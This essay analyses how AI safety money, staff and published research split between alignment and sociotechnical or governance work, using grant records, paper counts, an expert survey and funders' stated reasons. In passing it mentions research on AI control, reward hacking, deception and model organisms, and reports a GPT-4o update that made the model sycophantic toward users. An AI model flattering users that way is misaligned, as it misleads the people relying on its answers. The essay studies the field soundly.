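Coefficient's largest AI safety grant to date is $160 million for Resolution, Irving's new alignment organisation. That is nearly as much as Coefficient committed to its whole AI safety portfolio in 2024. Assuming, as a guess, that a non-technical employee costs $200,000 a year, the same sum would pay for everyone on McAleese's non-technical list for about 20 months.

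It is unclear whether Coefficient's totals include governance grants, but most seem to be excluded. The stated scope does not mention governance, Coefficient has a separate call for governance proposals, and it recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

However, some may be inside. Coefficient Giving presents the Epoch grant as an example of its expansion in AI safety. One of the two grantmakers who recommended it was Catherine Brewer, whom a Coefficient Giving newsletter lists as a member of the AI Governance and Policy team. "Fieldbuilding" is also ambiguous, since a training programme can produce both alignment researchers and policy staff.

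Individual grant records don't resolve this. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* reproduces the description of a 2025 grant of $28.7 million over three years to pay for a larger technical research team, an internship and fellowship programme, and a governance team. The description doesn't break down the sum among them. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records an $11.5 million grant to a policy think tank under the same fund, Navigating Transformative AI, but the totals in the 2026 announcement may cover only part of that fund.

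The announcement gives amounts for four AI grants, which total about $308 million. Three are the grants to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch, and the fourth is $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. If Resolution and Tsimerman's institute count as alignment, Redwood as system controls and Epoch as sociotechnical work, the shares are 55%, 23% and 22%. But Coefficient chose these grants to illustrate its ambitions, so they may not resemble the rest of its portfolio.

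### Grant databases and other funders

Coefficient's own figure for its 2024 spending, $168 million, is higher than an outside estimate for the entire field. That estimate, based on public grant databases and updated in January 2025, put AI safety grants that year at $111.2 million from all funders, including $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called.

Part of the gap exists because Coefficient's figure has a broader scope that includes security and fieldbuilding. Funders also publish some grants late and others never. Still, anyone relying on the databases would have missed more than $100 million from the largest funder. If governance and technical grants are missing at different rates, the databases also give the wrong ratio between them. Funders may be least eager to publicise political advocacy.

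The same databases are the main source for longer trends. In one dataset of grants, compiled in July 2026, governance funding rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. Technical safety received $24.6 million in 2023, 57% of the combined total for that year.

Large grants can distort such a series. In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years, an average of $11 million a year, to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. If the 2023 figure leaves this grant out, adding $11 million would raise governance funding to $29.4 million, more than technical safety received. A fair comparison would also have to spread out technical grants, such as the $30 million Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017.

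The dataset lists about $764 million in individual grants and government programmes from 2005 onward. The largest category is field-building, with $326 million. About $125 million of that is the original £100 million for Britain's taskforce on AI models, which became the AI Security Institute. McAleese divides the institute's staff between technical evaluation and governance. If the taskforce's money were counted under evaluations instead, field-building would fall to about $201 million and evaluations would rise from $97 million to about $222 million.

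Other philanthropists will probably matter more in 2026 than before. A mid-2026 list of funders, based largely on best guesses, implies total AI safety giving of roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. The 2026 total includes an expected $1 billion from Coefficient, $350 million from Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The Longview figure comes from doubling its giving in the first half of the year. Some money appears twice in the list because one funder gave it to another.

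The list doesn't divide these sums by kind of work. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that the organisation directed more than $50 million to over 50 projects in 2025, and that its priorities in AI included policy advocacy in the United States. The projects also covered other catastrophic risks, so not all of this money went to AI safety.

Coefficient's governance spending in 2025 can be estimated only roughly by subtraction. The list of funders puts all its public AI grants that year at $400 million, including governance, and Coefficient reports $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, which leaves $49 million. The true amount could be well above or below that, because the $400 million excludes unpublished grants and the two sources may assign grants to different years.

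Whether to count money from foundations concerned with AI's social effects also depends on the definition of AI safety. In October 2025, ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme on subjects such as democracy, education and work. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's wide definition, much of its research would count as sociotechnical work. Coefficient Giving would exclude most of it, because its call for governance proposals accepts only work with major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI. The programme would average $100 million a year, so including or excluding it could easily change the ratio more than any correction to McAleese's lists.

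### Two British grant programmes

Britain's AI Security Institute has run one grant programme for alignment and another for sociotechnical work. Its Alignment Project had £27 million available and awarded its first 60 grants in February 2026 (UK AI Security Institute, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). Its Systemic AI Safety Grants support 20 projects with up to £200,000 each (UK AI Security Institute, *Strengthening AI Resilience*). The first phase of that programme accounted for £4 million of the planned £8.5 million (UK government, *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*).

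Alignment received 87% of the money in the two completed rounds, or 76% if one counts the full £8.5 million for systemic safety. It accounted for 75% of the projects. Alignment grants were larger, averaging about £450,000, and could go up to £1 million.

Only part of the £27 million is British public money. The Alignment Project's backers also include Canadian and Australian public bodies, several philanthropic funders, and companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, but the announcement does not give the British government's share. If that share were £10 million, a hypothetical figure, the government's own split would be 54% for alignment and 46% for systemic safety, counting the full £8.5 million for the latter. The 87% reflects what an international coalition and one small British programme supported more than it reflects the institute's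 priorities.

The systemic programme resembles sociotechnical work as its critics and engineers describe it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* connects the programme to research on AI's effects on people and society, and to safety engineering, citing Dobbe. One grant went to a company called Newton's Tree for work on integrating and overseeing language models in clinical care, which is similar to the hospital example. Another went to Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham, who is developing ways to investigate AI safety incidents and learn from them.

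But the portfolio also includes research at Oxford on AI decision theory, intended to help AI systems make better-aligned choices, and a project at Imperial College London on running models confidentially. Judging by their titles, about seven of the twenty projects mainly study the behaviour or engineering of AI systems. Counting those seven as technical, at £200,000 each, would raise the technical share from 87% to 92%.

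The Alignment Project is mixed too. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, the project's scope includes stopping AI systems from carrying out harmful actions they attempt, which is a matter for system controls. One of its grants went to a group led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who plan to design institutions and "rules of the game" around deployed AI.

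The Alignment Project received over 800 applications for 60 grants, and the systemic programme received over 300 for 20, so both turned away more than nine in ten applicants. Neither seems to have lacked applicants, though these counts don't show how many of the applications were good.

These rounds may also be a poor guide to what the UK AI Security Institute does next. The systemic programme has closed to applications. In February 2026 the institute expected to hold a second round of alignment grants that summer, but it later wrote that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It also has a Challenge Fund, worth £5 million according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists the fund's subjects as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience, so dividing its money between alignment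 and sociotechnical work would require a list of the individual grants.

### Developers and companies that sell assurance

The largest unknown is what AI developers spend on safety. The funding estimate that missed much of Coefficient's giving put combined safety spending by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, at about $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million). It multiplied the size of each safety team by average pay, then doubled the result to cover other costs. Doubling is probably too little for companies that run experiments on large models, since total expenses at Redwood Research were already 3.3 times wages.

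The estimate is also several years old, and the companies have grown much larger since then. Nobody outside them can check how much computing power alignment researchers receive. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team in July 2023 and disbanded the team the following May. It never put a dollar value on that promise, so lists of grants leave it out.

Developers also employ policy staff, security engineers and people who investigate misuse. Anyone counting safety staff would have to decide which of them to include, and whether to include lawyers who spend much of their time on AI regulation. Alignment would probably still get the larger share of what developers spend on the most severe risks, but nobody has published figures to confirm this.

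The companies that sell assurance are just as hard to count. In 2024 the British government estimated that about 520 firms sold AI assurance in the United Kingdom and employed more than 12,000 people. Much of their work probably concerns privacy, bias or legal compliance in ordinary products, which many safety researchers would leave out of a count like this. But adding even 5% of these employees to McAleese's count would more than double its sociotechnical side and reduce the technical share from 56% to about 36%.

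Investors have put about $268 million into five start-ups that the July 2026 dataset classifies as safety companies. Goodfire, which raised $50 million, works on interpretability. The other four, Protect AI, HiddenLayer, Gray Swan and Lakera, mainly sell security for AI systems. McAleese lists Gray Swan and Lakera with three FTEs each, although they raised $40 million and $20 million respectively. Including their commercial staff would greatly increase the count of people working on system controls, but anyone doing so would have to decide whether protecting a customer's chatbot from hackers is AI safety work.

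### Comparing the counts

The ratios in the table list technical or alignment work first and non-technical or sociotechnical work second. Each source divides the two categories differently.

| Source | Scope | Ratio | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese, 2022 estimate | Staff at AI safety organisations | 75:25 | It probably missed many non-technical organisations |
| McAleese, 2025 estimate | Staff at AI safety organisations | 55:45 | Staff numbers are guesses, and those for developers look low |
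| McAleese's original 2025 lists, with evaluators moved | The same staff | 47:53 | Some of the evaluators also do alignment research |
| July 2026 grant dataset | Grants in 2023 | 57:43 | Databases omit many grants, and multi-year grants distort single years |
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion in expected commitments for 2026 | None | The total has no breakdown and may include some governance |
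| UK AI Security Institute and UK government | First rounds of two grant programmes | 87:13 | Other funders supplied part of the alignment money, and both programmes are mixed |
| AI developers | Internal safety budgets | None | The companies don't publish them |

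## Counts of published research

AI developers don't publish their safety budgets, but they do publish papers, which researchers have counted. The leading companies write mostly about models before release and seldom about what happens once people use them. The counts alone can't show that the companies divide their money badly, as critics of alignment research might argue. That would also require knowing what the papers cost, what work the companies leave unpublished, and how much research on each topic would be enough.

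### Five companies and six universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, mostly on language models. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from six American universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. The study classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability.

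The study confusingly calls all 1,178 papers "AI governance research", although they include work on training methods and interpretability. Policy and governance is only one of its eight categories, so the total doesn't show what share of the papers are about governance.

Strauss and colleagues found most of the papers in OpenAlex, an open research database, by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model" and "transformer", and took others from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. A second search picked out papers with words such as "safety", "bias" or "testing". An OpenAI language model then rejected about two-thirds of those and assigned each remaining paper to a single category, based on its title and abstract. They don't report how often the model's results matched a human reader's.

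The counts are also weighted by authorship, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI. After weighting, safety papers made up 17% of the companies' papers on generative AI (255 of 1,527) and 12% of the universities' (438 of 3,578).

Strauss and colleagues give no percentages for the eight categories, but the order of the bars in their chart of company papers suggests the ranking below. The last column compares their categories with the division between alignment and sociotechnical work.

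| Category, from most company papers to fewest | What it includes | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | Benchmarks, audits, tests of robustness | Mostly assurance |
| Alignment | Training methods, deception, reward hacking | Alignment |
| Privacy and security | Attacks on models, theft of models, private data | Mixed |
| Interpretability and transparency | Explaining how a model reaches its output | Mostly alignment |
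| Ethics and bias | Bias in data and training, harm to marginalised groups | Mixed |
| Post-deployment risks and model traits | Addictiveness, persuasion, commercial misuse | Mostly sociotechnical |
| Policy and governance | Laws, standards, company disclosure | Governance |
| Multi-agent and agentic safety | Autonomous agents, conflicts between agents | Mixed |

Company research on alignment and on testing grew markedly between 2020–2022 and 2023–2025. Policy and post-deployment risks were among the least-studied topics in both periods, and companies published very little on agents. *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026), the peer-reviewed version, uses the same sample, so it doesn't show whether companies have published more about agents since March 2025.

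Strauss and colleagues conclude that company research increasingly concentrates on the period before deployment. The largest category is testing, which is mostly assurance, so this is not the same as concentrating on alignment. As with the staff counts, counting testing as sociotechnical could turn a large technical majority into a nearly even split.

But most of this testing takes place in the laboratory. Strauss and colleagues used two AI models to sort the testing papers, and the models classified only about 15–35% as dealing substantively with deployed systems. The proportion was similar for companies and universities. Both models left many papers unclassified, so the range is rough.

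The companies' declining interest in ethics and bias is also hard to interpret, because some of the decline could come from a change in how papers are labeled. Strauss and colleagues treat bias as a deployment problem, although they note that researchers usually trace it to a model's data or training. They think companies now handle bias as part of the model's personality, to be settled before release. Since each paper has only one category, a study of how to train a less biased model might have counted as ethics in 2021 and as alignment in 2024.

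### What the 4% and 6% measure

The study's best-known finding is that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers deal with high-stakes deployment topics. These figures come from a separate keyword search, which found 67 company papers and 217 university papers after weighting. The counts for each topic in the table add up to slightly more than these totals, presumably because some papers match several topics.

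| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Share classified as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 38% |
| Accuracy | 24 | 28 | 55% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 18% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 85% |
| Effects on behaviour | 6 | 16 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 28% |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 94% |

The percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the AI Disclosures Project's summary of the study, mistakenly presents 96% as the share of the companies' "safety" outputs that stop before deployment. Only 17% of the companies' papers are about safety, so a low figure for deployment was almost inevitable.

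A rough correction using the last column of the table gives about 114 matching papers that are safety research, or 16% of the 693 safety papers from companies and universities together. That is about three times the share that the headline figures suggest. Papers that match several topics would make the true figure somewhat lower.

Some keywords are narrow and others are broad. The medical search used the keywords "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would have missed a study of how "physicians" check an AI's drafts for their "patients". The finance search matched any paper with the word "financial", and more than four-fifths of its results were not safety research. "Reward-hacking" counts as an effect on behaviour, although it is a standard alignment topic.

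Universities published 2.3 times as many generative AI papers as the companies overall, but about six times as many on medicine and on misinformation. The companies published nearly as many as the universities on accuracy, which includes false answers and coding errors. Customers notice false answers, so this fits Strauss and colleagues' view that commercial incentives shape what companies study. They also blame the influence of people worried about existential risk, but a count of papers can't separate the two causes.

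### Counts with other boundaries

The companies look even more focused on alignment in an earlier study. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about better ways to train models on human feedback, 24% were about mechanistic interpretability, 13% were about robustness (how well a model behaves on unusual inputs) and 11% were evaluations of dangerous capabilities. If evaluations count as assurance and everything else as alignment, the ratio of alignment to assurance papers is 89:11.

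That ratio results mainly from what Delaney and colleagues chose to count. They excluded research on fixing systems already in use, technical tools for governance, and the settings in which AI operates. These exclusions suited their question, which was about developing safe models, but they removed most sociotechnical work from the count.

Gaps in published research can close quickly. A 2024 count found no company papers on controlling AI that may be misaligned, but by 2025 such controls were part of Google DeepMind's safety plan. A funder who assumed in 2024 that the gap would last could have paid for work that the company was about to do.

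To reduce this problem, Delaney and colleagues considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They expected companies to remain uninterested in three areas: multi-agent safety, systems that are safe by design, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study how that happens. A forecast like this is more useful to a funder than a count because it concerns what will happen without a grant. But all three areas are technical, so the forecast helps a funder choose among technical projects more than between technical and sociotechnical ones.

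Conference papers are split much more evenly between safety and ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant results. Of the 6,442 papers left, 44.6% matched only safety terms, 45.9% only ethics terms and 9.5% both.

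This near-tie depends on the choice of conferences, two of which specialise in ethics or fairness. The categories of safety and ethics also don't correspond to alignment and sociotechnical work. A method for removing gender bias from a model's training data counts as ethics, but it changes the model rather than the institutions around it. Adding law and policy journals would probably have increased the sociotechnical share, while adding the online forums where alignment researchers post their work would have increased the alignment share.

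Roytburg and Miller mainly wanted to know whether the two communities work together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community, and that 5% of papers provide more than 85% of the connections between the two. They conclude that cross-disciplinary work is fragile. But about half of the researchers with at least two papers in the sample had published work that matched both lists, so many individuals work in both areas. Removing the 100 best-connected authors from a network of 4,564 raised the share of collaborations within one community only to 85.8%, and removing 400 raised it to 90.7%. The study gives some support to funding joint projects like those Curtis and colleagues propose, but no reason to favour either community.

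Researchers have also classified safety tests by how much of the real setting they include. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes three layers. In the hospital, a capability test would check whether the model calculates doses correctly by itself. A human interaction test would check whether doctors notice when it gets one wrong. A systemic impact test might track what happens to patients' trust, or to junior doctors' skills, when hundreds of hospitals use the same agent.

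The 2023 survey identified capability tests as the main approach to safety evaluation and found gaps elsewhere. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) explains that capability tests can give an early warning of harm but are not sufficient evidence that harm occurs in practice. Strauss and colleagues' later estimate of 15–35% for tests that deal with deployment is consistent with the survey's findings. Counting all testing as sociotechnical work would therefore include much that never involves the people or places that use AI, such as doctors or hospitals.

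### From papers to spending

Papers can take very different amounts of money and time. The computing for an experiment that retrains a large model may cost more than a team of social scientists spends in a year, while an alignment theorist may need only a salary. A year of observing doctors on a ward could produce one paper, and a team with a good benchmark could produce five in the same time.

The companies also choose what to publish. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons safety research may go unpublished: it may help competitors build more capable models, it may matter to national security, or nobody may want to spend time writing a paper. They add that the reasons vary by subject. Interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish, whereas some work on resisting attacks could help attackers.

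Suppose a company runs 50 alignment projects and 50 deployment projects, all at the same cost. If it publishes 60% of the alignment projects and 10% of the deployment projects, outsiders see 30 alignment papers and 5 deployment papers, and conclude that alignment gets 86% of the effort when it gets half. If each alignment project instead costs three times as much as a deployment project, alignment gets 75% of the money, but the paper counts stay the same. These publication rates are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.

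Publication rates can change too. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite a *Financial Times* report that the company was holding back research for competitive reasons. A drop in its papers on a topic might therefore mean that the company stopped the work, or that the work became too valuable to share.

Deployment work is especially likely to appear somewhere other than a research paper. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, which describe a new model's tests and known risks. Developers also publish threat reports about people who misuse their products, such as an Anthropic report on recruitment fraud and networks of political accounts on social media. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI file voluntary reports on risk management under the G7's Hiroshima process. OECD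 (2025) found in these reports that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. The companies were describing themselves, so this is weak evidence that the work is good, but it does suggest that they spend money on it.

Content moderation shows how far paper counts and spending can diverge. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database, yet they describe content moderation as widely deployed. Companies must be paying for these controls. They publish very little about how well the controls work, which is a problem for outsiders but doesn't mean that companies neglect the work.

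Governance work is even harder to find in these databases. Strauss and colleagues' main search required terms such as "language model" in the title or abstract, so a paper about legal liability for "artificial intelligence" would usually not qualify. Much policy work never becomes a paper, and someone who spends two years helping to draft a standard may have no publications from it. CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown, maintains an archive of laws, regulations, standards and other governance documents from around the world. Its *Operationalizing AI Guidance* draws on more than 1,200 resources, including industry reports and other material outside academic publishing.

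Counts can also miss alignment research. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed safety research, acknowledges that it leaves out preprints, where safety research often first appears, and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Roytburg and Miller also excluded preprints. A count of peer-reviewed papers probably understates alignment research, and one that includes preprints but no policy documents probably understates governance research.

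Citations don't measure spending any better. The companies' papers average 78 citations and the universities' 22, which suggests that the companies influence other researchers more. But a few famous papers dominate the totals. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to omit an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total by more than 70%, with no change in its spending.

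### When a small share is too small

Showing that companies neglect deployment research requires a benchmark for how much of it there should be, which even perfect spending figures would not provide. Delaney and colleagues warn that their study is not enough on its own for funders to identify good opportunities. A funder would also have to judge how promising each kind of research is, whether it might cause harm, and which institutions are best placed to do it.

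The universities are one possible benchmark, since they have less reason to avoid embarrassing topics. If the companies had devoted 6% of their papers to the high-stakes topics, as the universities did, they would have published about 26 more such papers in just over five years. That is a modest shortfall for five of the world's largest AI developers, and it hardly seems to justify the alarm about 4%. But universities may avoid deployment research because they can't get the data, in which case 6% is also too low.

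Strauss and colleagues suggest using lawsuits as a guide to what researchers should study. They mention cases against Character.ai over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and nearly 30 lawsuits over copyright. They found no papers on addiction or on the relationships people form with AI. It is hard to believe that these topics need no research, given the deaths and injuries at stake.

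Lawsuits are a poor guide to the whole budget, however, because they cover harms that have already happened to somebody who can sue and leave out catastrophes that haven't occurred. They also don't show whether research would help. The companies published about two papers on copyright, but courts and licensing agreements may settle those disputes without further research. An alignment researcher who expects superintelligence within a few years could accept every figure in the study and still think the companies publish too little on alignment.

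A low count is perhaps most useful as a reason to look closer. A funder can use it to find a question on which a single good study might reveal a lot, such as how often doctors approve an AI's mistakes. The funder would still need to check whether a company is already studying the question privately, and whether anyone outside the company could study it.

### Access to deployment data

Strauss and colleagues mainly recommend giving outsiders access to data on how people use AI systems. They do not propose a different division of research spending. AI companies already collect detailed records of prompts, outputs, errors and interventions by safety filters, but have commercial and legal reasons not to publish what they learn from them. Outside researchers have fewer such reasons, but must rely on press reports, incident databases and old collections of chats.

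For high-risk uses, they propose that companies provide three streams of data through a secure connection. The first would summarise activity, with enough random noise added to hide individual users. The second would contain detailed records of the system's inputs, its outputs and any safeguards that intervened. The third would describe the model's version, training and known limitations, so that researchers could connect a failure to a particular model.

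Access would come in tiers. Verified academics could see limited samples, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies and researchers who took part in good faith would get some legal protection. Strauss and colleagues compare this to US banking, where banks must report suspicious transactions but customers can't sue them for reports made in good faith.

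As with auditing, money can't easily replace access to data, so access could matter more than a change in how money and talent are divided. Data and research effort each add little here without more of the other, and data is scarcer. If a foundation doubled its grants for research on deployed AI but researchers still had only press reports, they would mostly write more papers about the same incidents. With the hospital's logs, the original team could measure how often the agent drafts a wrong order, how often doctors correct it, and whether they correct fewer at the end of a shift.

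Alignment research would also benefit from better deployment data. In spring 2025, users complained that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model had made it agree with them too readily. According to the AI Disclosures Project, OpenAI later admitted that it had no specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy. Sycophancy is an alignment failure, and the public noticed it in ordinary use. Better data could help researchers see which failures survive training, and so make additional alignment funding more valuable too.

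The data could also supply part of the missing benchmark. A funder would have a reason to spend on record software if most serious errors logged in hospitals began with merged patient files, and more reason to fund alignment work if most began with the model's own reasoning.

The proposal has practical weaknesses. Small samples may miss rare failures. If a dangerous error occurs once in a million conversations, a random sample of 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing one, and noise added for privacy could make it harder to spot. Auditors with broader access would be more likely to find it, but their confidentiality agreements might prevent them from telling anyone else.

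The developer may not have some of the most important data. In the hospital example, the vendor and the hospital know which orders doctors signed and what happened to the patients. Strauss and colleagues point out that Clio, Anthropic's privacy-protecting tool for studying conversations, covered people using Anthropic's own app but left out businesses that built products on its models. A rule that applied only to developers could therefore miss much of what happens in hospitals, where patient confidentiality would also make data harder to share than it is for an ordinary chatbot.

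Disclosure rules may also work poorly. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examines laws in California and the European Union that require developers to describe their training data, and argues that current policies fall short of their goals. Deployment logs are a different kind of data, but a law could easily produce summaries too vague for researchers to use. Even excellent logs would cover only the systems people use now. They would do little to resolve Irving's worry about models more capable than their supervisors, because the people reading the logs might not recognise the most serious failures.

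## How experts and funders judge the next dollar

To choose the next grant, a funder has to judge what extra work would achieve, which can't be read off counts of the field's current staff, money and papers. Many researchers and funders have published their judgements. These are evidence, but they are usually about a narrower question than how to divide money between alignment and sociotechnical work.

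### A survey of technical researchers

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. Of the 515 people invited, mainly lead authors of papers in those areas, 53 replied. The paper reports a response rate of 10.6%, although 53 out of 515 is 10.3%.

Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated areas within them for importance and tractability on five-point scales. Importance was how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. Tractability was how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a score out of 25. They dropped 29 areas with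 fewer than three ratings on either scale, which left 76. The table shows some of them.

| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 1 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 2 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Debate between AI models | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 |
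| Controlling access to a model's weights | 44 | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |
| Human-AI interaction | 57 | 3.20 | 3.50 | 11.20 |
| Training models on feedback from other AI systems | 69 | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.68 |
| Mathematical analysis of how training finds its solutions | 76 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left governance and sociotechnical work out of their survey, so it can't show whether technical work deserves more money than governance. They hoped later surveys would cover the omitted work. Of the 43 respondents who gave their background, 84% worked in computer science or machine learning and 7%, or three people, in public policy or governance.

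The 29 dropped areas include all 20 on fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, among them auditing methods and ways to prevent AI from concentrating power. Hardly anyone rated the dropped areas, so their absence from the ranking doesn't mean that experts rated them poorly.

Even so, the results give little support to the expectation that technical researchers favour alignment. Six of the top ten areas concern better tests of dangerous capabilities, which is assurance. Of the twelve areas on training methods or techniques for supervising very capable models, the highest-ranked came 27th. A funder who counts testing as sociotechnical could cite this survey in favour of sociotechnical work.

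But the two-year limit probably makes testing rank higher. A team can build a new test and publish its results within two years, whereas a theory of how to supervise superintelligence might take longer and matter more. The $10 million limit also puts expensive work at a disadvantage. Respondents thought controlling access to model weights was very important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes over two to five years for problems like this. A foundation with $100 million might therefore want quite a different ranking.

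The exact ranks are fragile too. Only three people rated the top area's importance, and all of them gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, the area would have come sixth. The result for monitoring agents is more reliable, since nine people rated it and mostly agreed.

The scores also don't measure good done per dollar. Two people could both strongly agree that an area would "significantly" reduce risk when one has a 2% reduction in mind and the other 50%. And 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, which is unsurprising because they were rating fields they had chosen.

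The survey also didn't ask respondents to subtract any harm the research might do. One respondent worried that forecasting new abilities would help people build more dangerous systems. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, a post by someone who mostly gives grants of less than $50,000, makes a similar complaint about evaluations, calling them "massively overinvested in". Its main objection is that a test can warn of a misaligned superintelligence but can't fix it. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that testing for dangerous capabilities is underfunded. Part of the disagreement is about which harms to prevent. A warning is much more useful when people can respond by withdrawing a product than when nobody knows how to make the next one safe.

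Nobody appears to have published a survey from 2025 or 2026 in which safety researchers compared technical with policy work. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the few earlier expert surveys covered either governance practices or general attitudes to AI safety.

### The reasons funders give

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving said it was giving more and deciding faster because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity work cites progress in AI coding, AI companies' revenue growth and personal daily use of the technology. In its 2025 call for technical research, Coefficient Giving had noted that many researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade, and gave the risk of misaligned systems as a reason to prepare.

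Shorter timelines make money more urgent but don't determine where it should go. A theory of alignment and an international treaty may both take too long to develop, so a funder would have to judge whether each project could finish in time. Most of Coefficient Giving's AI teams specialise in a subject and hedge across different timelines, while one newer team plans specifically for AI arriving within a few years. The organisation gives no equivalent reasoning for how much each subject should get.

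Coefficient Giving also expects many new donors. It thinks money given to organisations today is worth more than money that arrives in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. It encourages grantees to ask for larger budgets, including for computing power and competitive salaries. Both kinds of work can use higher salaries, but a laboratory can also spend millions more on computing within months, while a policy institute has no obvious equivalent. Advice to spend more quickly may therefore unintentionally favour technical work.

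Coefficient Giving says its main limit is its own staff time. It has simplified its procedures so that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation.

Other funders have different aims. The OpenAI Foundation has a programme called "AI resilience", which suggests preparing society for AI at least as much as changing the models. Some of the foundation's recent vacancies fit that description. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 448* relays advertisements for someone to lead research on the economics of transformative AI, and for a director to support cyber defence through formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software. Other jobs concern disease and charities' use of AI. The advertisements don't show how much money any of this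 will get.

The British government has justified both its alignment grants and its systemic safety grants partly by their benefits to the economy. A funder with that aim would care a lot about hospitals that hesitate to buy an unreliable AI agent, and might care less about a theory that matters only for superintelligence.

Humanity AI, the coalition of ten American foundations, wants the public to have more say over AI. John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, thinks the stakes are "too high to defer decisions to a handful of companies", according to Observer's *10 Major Foundations Pledge $500M to Keep A.I. Focused on Humanity* (2025). Members must make grants in at least one of five areas, which eWeek's *Humanity AI Pledges $500M to Put People at Center of AI Revolution* (2025) lists as democracy, education, culture, work and security. The security area includes high standards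 for AI developers. EPIC's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI* (2025) reports that one planned recipient is a privacy rights group.

These foundations chose their subjects in advance, so their grants aren't evidence that they compared those subjects with alignment research and found them better. The same is true of smaller calls for proposals, such as Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, which offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Astralis argues that AI development is more likely to go well if a wider range of democracies shape it. That may be a good reason to spend something on the subject, but $10 million could still be too much or too little.

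### Whether research can absorb billions

*How to actually spend billions on AI safety*, a post on the blog The Counterfactual, argues that research can't use the money that may soon be available, because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. It proposes spending billions on mass media and politics instead, since film producers, advertisers and campaign staff already know how to use such sums.

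It also argues that technical safety advances are "effectively optional" until legislation requires companies to use them. One of its examples is a strike on Minab that, by its account, killed 120 children and involved a military AI system working as designed. It argues that alignment research could not have prevented the strike, but that rules on human oversight might have.

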